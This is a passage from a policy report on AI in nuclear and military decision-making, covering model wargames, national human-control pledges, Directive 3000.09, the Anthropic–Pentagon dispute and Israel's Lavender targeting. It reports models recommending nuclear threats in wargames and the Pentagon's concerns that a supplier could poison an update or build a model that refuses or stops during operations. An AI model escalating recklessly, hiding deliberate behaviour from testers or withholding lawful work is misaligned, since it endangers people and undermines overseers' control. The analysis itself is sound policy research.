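Matlin argues that no wargame using a language model should inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that outsiders can check. For now, he would use such games to look for faults in the models. Payne is more hopeful and thinks models could explore thousands of crises, provided researchers first establish where the models' reasoning matches people's.

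A ministry would have to test the exact system it meant to use, because instructions, documents and software tools can all change a model's answers. It would need to ask each question many times, vary the country, wording, language and deadline, and repeat the tests after every substantial update. By the rule of thumb used above for false alarms, 300 runs without a nuclear recommendation would give 95% confidence that the true rate of such recommendations was below 1%, but only in situations like those tested.

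It would also need answers from people. Jensen and colleagues have no human results for comparison, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need many of them. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether threatening nuclear force in 20% of answers is reckless or about what experienced officials would do. An earlier CSIS project, *Algorithmic Stability*, shows that suitable players are available, because its wargames used people with at least ten years in national security.

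The most useful experiment would randomly assign some human teams to receive a language model's advice and others to work without it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends experimental wargames for studying how decision-support AI could affect nuclear crises. Running enough of them would be expensive. If 10% of unaided teams escalated to nuclear threats and the advice doubled that share, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the advice raised the share to 40%, they would need about 32 in each group.

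Researchers should not judge models by restraint alone. A model that always advised backing down would never recommend a nuclear strike, but it could encourage a rival to keep pushing, as GPT-5.2's passivity did in the games without deadlines. Researchers could also score a model's forecasts in scenarios where a rival suddenly changes course, and plant errors in its summaries to see whether the human teams notice them.

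## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, but their statements cover different steps: informing the decision, making it, carrying out the order, and ending a strike. A state may pledge to reserve one of these steps for people and still leave the others open to software.

### The United States

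In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended that leading states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, suggested such a pledge to the government later that year. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast transcript, he recalls that Defense Department officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make the decision. He thinks they accepted a sentence about it partly because they had "bigger fish to fry".

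In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, its main statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Including decisions to end nuclear use matters because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. If software managed a series of strikes, a president who wanted to stop would need people able to halt the remaining launches.

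Congress then put a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A positive action is presumably something a person must do before a launch can proceed, such as turning a key, so a system that launched unless somebody objected would not comply. But section 1638, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, does not require a person to check the information that reaches the president.

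The Trump administration restored the wider scope in its May 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference. It promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop nuclear use. This version leaves out the words "all actions critical to". That could broaden the promise, since it no longer covers only critical actions, or narrow it, since one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. Nothing public shows whether the drafters intended either.

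### Britain and France

Britain promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" suggests that elected leaders, not only military officers, must keep control.

In a joint working paper submitted to the NPT conference in August 2022, Britain, France and the United States committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The paper resembles the American review but doesn't specifically mention ending a strike. France repeated the commitment in its report to the 2026 conference.

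### China and the Biden–Xi statement

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked for about two years to get China to make such a statement, according to Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official at the US National Security Council. The statement was much simpler than the American policy. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both governments' summaries of a meeting counts as a success with China, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

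China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, so as to prevent unauthorised actions. The sentence does not single out nuclear weapons or specify which systems are relevant.

Neither Chinese text would restrict the military uses that most interest Chinese analysts. According to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), these analysts hope AI will improve commanders' battlefield awareness and speed up decisions, but they also recognise that faster decisions and inaccurate assessments could make nuclear use more likely. Yuan describes human control in this debate as a matter of degree and as one of three factors that affect the danger, along with whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure and whether AI favours attack over defence. The Biden–Xi sentence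 covers only human control, and only at the moment of decision.

### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference assures other states that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to an unofficial translation. It adds that the country's highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. This wording could cover everything from storing warheads to launching them, but it doesn't identify any action that software may not take.

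India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" could cover raising alert levels, moving warheads and ending a strike, although Misri may have meant only the decision to launch.

In a reply to a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supported that principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Supporting a principle is slightly weaker than promising to follow it. But Pakistan also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, and that document's sentence on nuclear weapons closely follows the American, British and French working paper, so Pakistan's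 position is broader than its reply suggests.

### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association survey, last reviewed in July 2026, contains no pledge by Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so a promise to keep them under human control would amount to admitting it has them.

North Korea's public position leans away from human control. Its nuclear forces law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command but also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would act on orders they already had. Existing orders seem more likely, since North Korea has limited early-warning equipment. Either way, the threat resembles the automated threats described earlier, and a pledge of human control would weaken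 it.

### How much the promises bind

None of the statements is a treaty. A new American president can rewrite a posture review, and a new British government can replace a defence strategy. Section 1638 has the firmest legal footing because only Congress can repeal it. But it states policy using the word "should", and gives other countries no right to complain of a breach.

Public promises can sometimes bind a state under international law even without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had to keep its leaders' public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because they had intended to be bound. The pledges on human control would be harder to enforce, partly because governments have given little sign that they meant to accept a legal duty. Compliance would also be harder to check, since an atmospheric test is a specific event that other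 countries can detect, while human control is a relationship between people and machines inside a secret system.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments have disavowed launch decisions by AI but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The Arms Control Association describes some of the same statements as commitments. The two descriptions are compatible if "formal" means legally binding.

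### Which steps the pledges cover

The table compares the wordings. "Assumed" means that the text regulates what happens before or after the decision and takes for granted that a leader makes it.

| Statement | Form | Information | Decision to use | Execution | Ending a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Defence strategy | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Working paper | Yes, if critical | Assumed | Yes, if critical | Not named |
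| US, October 2022 | Posture review | Yes, if critical | Assumed | Yes, if critical | Yes |
| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | Matching summaries of a meeting | No | Yes | No | No |
| US, section 1638 | Statute | No | Assumed | Yes | Not named |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | No | Yes | No | No |
| China, November 2025 | White paper | No | Unclear | Partly, through control of weapons | Not named |
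| India, February 2026 | Speech | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| US, May 2026 | Report to NPT conference | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Report to NPT conference | Unclear | Yes, by implication | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the three Western states' own pledges cover the information behind a decision to use nuclear weapons. AI is most likely to be useful in preparing that information, and its mistakes there are hardest for a leader to notice. All seven states agree only, in rough terms, that a person should make the decision itself.

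### A strike list approved in two minutes

Suppose a president learns of an apparent missile attack. An AI system has processed the warning data and intelligence reports and ranked five possible responses, with a nuclear strike on the enemy's missile bases first. The president has two minutes to decide, or 24 seconds for each option, and chooses the top-ranked one. Officers authenticate the order and crews launch the missiles.

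Suppose an elected leader takes two minutes to choose from a machine's list of options, and people carry out the order. This clearly satisfies the Biden–Xi sentence and the Indian statement, because a human makes the decision. It also satisfies section 1638, because people carry out the order, and Britain's 2022 strategy, because an elected leader is in control. China could point to a person who takes ultimate responsibility. Pakistan's wording might require more, since such a quick choice from a machine's list may not be "meaningful", but Pakistan has not defined the word. Russia's "decisive role" for human judgement raises the same problem.

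The wider American, British and French wordings also apply to the ranking, because it is surely critical to informing the decision. If the software sent its ranking straight to the president, no human was in the loop when it was prepared. If an officer had to approve the ranking first, the three governments could argue that they had kept their promise, even if the officer spent only five seconds on it. None of the wordings sets a minimum time, requires an alternative analysis or gives the officer access to the raw data.

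Small changes to the example show where the American and Chinese texts differ:

| What happens | Biden–Xi | Section 1638 | US report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves the ranking, the president chooses, and crews launch | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The ranking goes straight to the president, who chooses, and crews launch | Satisfied | Satisfied | Disputable |
| The president chooses, and software launches without further human action | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
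| Crews launch the first strike, and software then orders more by itself | Disputable | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Software chooses and launches | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

The fourth case is somewhat plausible. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region attack their assigned targets without a separate approval for each. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system has this autonomy now, but thinks planners might see benefits in it in 30 years. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that AI might take over many later ones, because "all bets are off" once nuclear war has begun. The written American policy is stricter, since it applies in all cases and covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons. If a former official who pushed for the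 policy expects that it might lapse after the first strike, a rival has little reason to assume that it would last longer.

A pledge can also hold while the danger changes a great deal. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest tracing how an AI error could pass through a command system and estimating the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose that false threat data enters the ranking software once in ten years, that backup systems miss one error in 100, and that officers with half an hour to check miss one in ten of the rest. The yearly chance that a list based on false data reaches the president is:

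0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the officers have only two minutes and miss nine in ten, the chance rises to 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. The figures are invented, but the ninefold increase comes entirely from having less time to check. In both cases, a human approves the list and a human orders the launch, so both could satisfy every pledge in the comparison. Saltini and Pan conclude that such pledges create a false sense of security unless states also limit the overall chance of an accidental launch.

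### Why the wording stays loose

One reason is that governments want AI in the steps before the final decision. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for detecting attacks. A pledge that covers only the final decision lets a government adopt such tools without breaking it. A pledge that described more precisely what information a human must check would be more likely to rule out a system that the government's armed forces wanted.

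Secrecy also makes detailed promises harder. To show that it had kept one, a state would have to reveal where it uses AI in its nuclear forces, which an enemy could use to look for weaknesses. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret". Russia has another reason for caution, since a detailed rule would lead others to ask how much of Perimeter still depends on people.

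States define key terms differently. Su and colleagues report that the American definition of NC3 includes the infrastructure for awareness, planning, decisions and the direction of forces, while Chinese usage refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems. A promise about "nuclear command" could therefore cover different equipment in each country. Some governments may also count a human on the loop as human control.

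Finally, governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new. Perry World House acknowledges this but thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to make rules for fast-changing AI. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years even if the models changed every few months.

More states will accept loose wording. Washington would probably not have got the Biden–Xi sentence if it had insisted on the whole American formula. The sentence also rules out an automated nuclear threat, which a government might want to make in a crisis. It is much less useful against the more likely danger of a leader trusting a mistaken summary, because nobody outside the room would know that anything had gone wrong.

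### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

Russia accepts human control in principle. In a comment on military AI that the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force bears responsibility. But it opposed putting several popular terms into international agreements, including "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement". It also rejected predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as technical standards. Its reason was that international law does not clearly define any of them.

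Russia is right that the terms are vague. As in the two-minute example, reasonable people could disagree about whether a president's control was meaningful, and a state might use the word "meaningful" to accuse a rival while excusing itself. But treaties often define their own terms, so the lack of a definition is a reason to negotiate one. Russia's promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is no more precise. Its objection would be more convincing if it had proposed a clearer test for nuclear weapons.

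Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" in its statement, but Russia opposes using that phrase in agreements. A text that all seven states could sign would therefore probably have to use plainer wording, such as that of the Biden–Xi sentence, or list specific actions that only people may perform.

### Talks since July 2026

In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. Officials from these states have met since then, but the public record does not show that they discussed this.

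The five NPT nuclear-weapon states met in New York in the week of 5 October. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes the meeting as part of an informal series, begun in 2010, in which officials explain their nuclear doctrines to each other. In April, France, which chairs the series, had proposed an agenda that included strategic risks, nuclear testing and the production of material for weapons, but did not specifically mention AI. None of the five governments has described what they discussed in October, so AI may have come up.

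The United States and China have made more progress on AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials could use these channels to discuss nuclear command, but the announcements did not commit them to do so.

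On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding between Donald Trump and Xi. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would extend the Biden–Xi idea from nuclear weapons to war in general, but it is unclear what counts as "major" and whether being "involved" means being able to say no. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

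Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, which could bring Russia into the discussion. But their declaration set no agenda for it, and China may limit its commitments. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, said Beijing had avoided committing itself to a three-way nuclear negotiation it considers unfair (Cole, 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*). Beijing might more readily accept a discussion of human control, because it would not require China to limit or reveal the size of its arsenal.

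## How do national policies limit military AI?

Pledges about nuclear decisions do not cover most military AI. A drone that picks its own targets has no role in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but it could destroy a missile base or radar that an enemy's nuclear forces also use. The main limits on such weapons are the rules that governments set for their own forces.

### Controls from purchase to use

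Suppose an army wants a drone that searches an area and attacks air-defence radars by itself. Its government can apply controls at several points:

| Control | What officials check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Whether troops could use the drone lawfully | Governments judge their own weapons and rarely publish the results |
| Testing | How often it attacks the wrong thing, including when an enemy jams it | Tests cover only the conditions that testers foresee |
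| Senior approval | Whether a named official accepts the remaining risk | The same official may be under pressure to field it quickly |
| Procurement terms | What the supplier must provide and what the buyer may do | The buyer can find a less demanding supplier |
| Rules of engagement | Where, when and against what commanders may use it | Leaders can loosen them in wartime, usually in secret |
| Audit logs | What the drone detected and who authorised its use | Logs achieve nothing unless somebody reads them |
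| Incident reports | What went wrong and who else uses the same software | Units have reasons to hide their mistakes |
| Legislative oversight | Whether elected members know about the policy and accept it | Members depend on the armed forces for information |

Legal review has the firmest basis in international law. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal. Britain, France, Russia and China belong to the protocol. The United States and India do not, but the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

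These controls mostly don't address nuclear risk. A lawyer would usually find an enemy's military radar a lawful target, even if it also warned of nuclear missiles, and a tester would count its destruction as a success. Of the controls in the table, rules of engagement are the most natural way to put such a radar off limits. A conventional weapon could therefore pass every other check and still threaten an enemy's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

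### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The United States has one of the most detailed published policies on autonomous weapons. Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

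The radar-hunting drone would go through these steps:

1. Officials classify the weapon, with the help of a flow chart. Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review. So do some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the drone: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need a test plan, a preliminary legal review, and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
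3. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts. The drone must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
4. Before fielding, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Lawyers complete their review.
5. In the field, commanders and operators must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, explains.
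6. If engineers change the software, they test it again.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group, but no major new limits. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, but not a human in the loop. A commander could meet this requirement by establishing that an area contains only enemy radars and then sending in unsupervised drones.

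The directive also has a large gap because it governs weapons but not the software that advises people what to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse the existing categories and that a smaller change, tightening the definitions, would help. This would make the directive easier to apply, but it alone would not extend the directive to a target list if a person approves each strike.

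### A directive under revision

The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rushed update could put American troops and allies at risk. In his letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how it would limit the danger if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

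The pressure for speed comes partly from the AI strategy that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued on 9 January 2026. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the strategy's "AI-first" approach, which would use AI in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy also aimed to give troops new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it let officials waive requirements not set by statute. In a section on "responsible AI", Hegseth promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and orders the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

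The strategy and the directive can operate together. The Pentagon could buy a language model under an "any lawful use" clause and build it into a drone, and the directive would then require senior officials to review the drone. But because the clause removes the limits set by suppliers, much more depends on what the updated directive requires, and the Pentagon sets that directive for itself and can rewrite or waive it.

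The Pentagon is meanwhile building an organisation to field these weapons faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires an act of Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. The 2023 directive applies to combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it unless the update creates an exception.

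### Britain, France, China, Russia and India

Britain comes closest to the American level of detail. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets five ethical principles and rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". To apply these principles, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, JSP 936, requires each part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones upwards. Outsiders cannot see which projects the responsible officers have stopped.

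In 2019 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee accepted partly autonomous ones if commanders keep control of them. Grantland and colleagues report that France created a defence AI agency in 2024, plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030, and has an agreement with the French company Mistral for models and services. They see a risk of relying too much on AI advice where standards for testing, audit and oversight are unclear.

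China has published principles but no comparable procedure for approving a weapon. Its 2021 position paper calls for caution and human control in the military use of AI. In 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a combat vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and military engineers are training AI to coordinate swarms of drones. Grantland and colleagues cite a Brookings Institution assessment that outsiders cannot judge with much confidence how mature such weapons are or whether China has fielded them.

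Russia's policy also consists mainly of declarations, including the statement quoted earlier that whoever decides to use force is responsible for it. Its use of military AI has developed fastest in Ukraine. Grantland and colleagues describe Russian programs that extract coordinates from drone video (Glaz) and calculate firing data for artillery (Groza), and a large effort in 2025 to collect video and strike results. Much of this is decision support, which even the American directive would not cover.

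India published a framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in October 2024. It gives developers and evaluators criteria for reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These are more useful to a tester than a general promise of human control, but unlike American policy, the framework does not create a public approval process for autonomous weapons.

| State | Most specific public text | Does it name who must approve or answer for a system? |
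|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 | Yes, by office |
| Britain | JSP 936 | Yes, by role |
| France | Ministerial statement and ethics committee opinion | Only in general terms |
| India | Evaluation framework | Mainly evaluation criteria |
| China | Position papers | No |
| Russia | Statements to other governments | No, beyond a general principle |

China and Russia may have strict internal rules that they keep secret. Such rules could prevent accidents, but they would do little to reassure a rival that has never seen them.

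### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the "any lawful use" policy led to an open conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed.

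In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

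Anthropic based its case on reliability and gaps in the law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

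The Pentagon saw the terms as a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Commanders would hardly have time to make such a call during a battle. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

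Two courts have since reached different conclusions, under different laws:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Main statute | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two to one |
| Effect | Strikes down one risk designation and blocks both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |

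In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She noted that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the government no longer relied on the claim that it could. The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin also pointed out that, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael had written "we are very close here" about a new contract.

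The majority in Washington was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgement. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously the risk that an over-restricted model could shut down during an operation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

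The fear of a poisoned update has some basis, because ordinary testing could miss behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden. That risk applies to any company's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon distrusted it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

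### Can a supplier's terms replace public law?

A supplier can contribute detailed knowledge of how its product fails, which a legislature usually lacks. Its contract terms can also take effect within weeks, while a statute may take years. If the law does not forbid a dangerous use, a contract may be the only external limit on it.

But Anthropic could not have enforced its limits, which Judge Lin's order describes as purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that the government version of Claude gave each one, so it would have learned of a breach only from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press. For example, Grantland and colleagues mention Claude's reported use in the American operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but the details remain unconfirmed.

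A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Even if nine out of ten companies refused to let their models control weapons, the Pentagon could buy from the tenth or download a model whose weights are public. A foreign government would have even less reason to rely on such terms, because the company and the Pentagon could change them in private.

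The Pentagon is right that a private company should not decide how a democracy fights, but its own standard of "any lawful use" is a strong limit only if the law is specific. American statutes leave most questions about autonomous weapons to a directive that the Pentagon writes. Anthropic's two restrictions would have been less controversial and more effective as acts of Congress. Suppliers could then concentrate on what they do best, such as giving the armed forces and legislators evidence about a model's error rates and known faults.

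### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report to it. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act, which also contains the nuclear provision discussed above, requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive. It also requires common standards for assessing AI models and creates a committee to study more advanced AI.

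These provisions make it harder to weaken the policy in secret. If the Pentagon has updated the directive, for example, the committees should know, even if the public does not. None of the provisions forbids any autonomous weapon or requires a person to approve an attack.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed firmer limits in March 2026. Her AI Guardrails Act would restrict lethal autonomous force without human authorisation, the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two restrictions closely resemble the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. As law, they would apply to every supplier and remain in force under a new defence secretary. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, though Slotkin could reintroduce it.

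In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) wants Congress to build on that proposal. He would require human approval for lethal or escalatory actions, explanations that a commander can read, records that auditors can check, and access to a model's internal workings for people with security clearance. He would also keep AI out of nuclear command entirely. Human approval and auditable records are feasible now, but explanations are harder to provide, as with the warning software described earlier.

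### Twenty seconds per target

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is the best-documented case of AI-assisted targeting that appears to have departed from official policy. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said Lavender estimated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

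According to these accounts, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that roughly 90% were correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check the target was a man. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone.

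The Israeli military disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants and saying that its systems help analysts cross-check information. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not seen the logs. But several officers gave consistent accounts, and if they are right, the army did not follow its own sensible written rule.

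Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers working 12 hours a day could finish in under two days. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about five months for the same ten officers. An army that wanted thousands of targets quickly would have needed far more analysts to check each one carefully.

Although the officers were formally still in the loop, their check was also poorly suited to catching the list's errors. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would catch a woman on the list, but not a policeman, a relative or a man with a similar name.

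Directive 3000.09 might not have prevented Israel's use of Lavender, because the system produced names and people chose whether to attack. The nuclear pledges have a similar gap, as the earlier example of the two-minute strike list shows. But the Israeli officers made many small decisions over a long campaign, while a single decision about nuclear use might get much more attention.

### What a clear policy would contain

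A policy that could have prevented this failure would need six elements. The wording below is an illustration for software that proposes targets:

| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The policy covers any software that names, ranks or locates targets, even if a person approves each attack. |
| Prohibited acts | Nobody may approve a target only because software proposed it, or attack a suspected nuclear site without the defence minister's consent. |
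| Responsible official | A named commander answers for each attack, and a named senior official answers for each system. |
| Required evidence | The official has error rates from realistic tests, and the commander has intelligence on each target that did not come from the software. |
| Reporting | Units keep a log of every approval and report suspected mistakes within three days to an inspector outside their chain of command. |
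| Penalty | The inspector can suspend the system, and anyone who skips the required check or orders others to skip it faces discipline. |

A policy's scope should depend on what the software does, not on whether it counts as a weapon. Otherwise, developers could avoid review by adding a button for a human to press. A broad scope would also subject simple mapping tools to review, so the policy could require less evidence for software that only displays information.

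The amount of evidence required should depend on how often the armed forces will use a system. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 300 realistic trials without a wrongful attack would support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. That rate might be acceptable for a weapon that a navy fires twice a year. But an army that used a weapon with the same test results 10,000 times could still make up to about 100 wrongful attacks.

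Reports should go to someone who can act on them. Armed forces have good reason to keep targeting logs secret, but they could give a legislature's defence committee yearly figures, including the number of proposed targets that officers rejected and the average time they spent reviewing each proposal. If officers rejected almost nothing and spent 20 seconds on each target, the committee would know that the human check had become a formality.

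The penalty has to reach the people who decide how fast names must be approved. An officer who must approve hundreds of names in a shift cannot examine each one properly, and punishing that officer would leave the quota in place. The commander who sets the quota, or a minister who knows about it and lets it continue, has more power to change the result.

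## What have international negotiations agreed?

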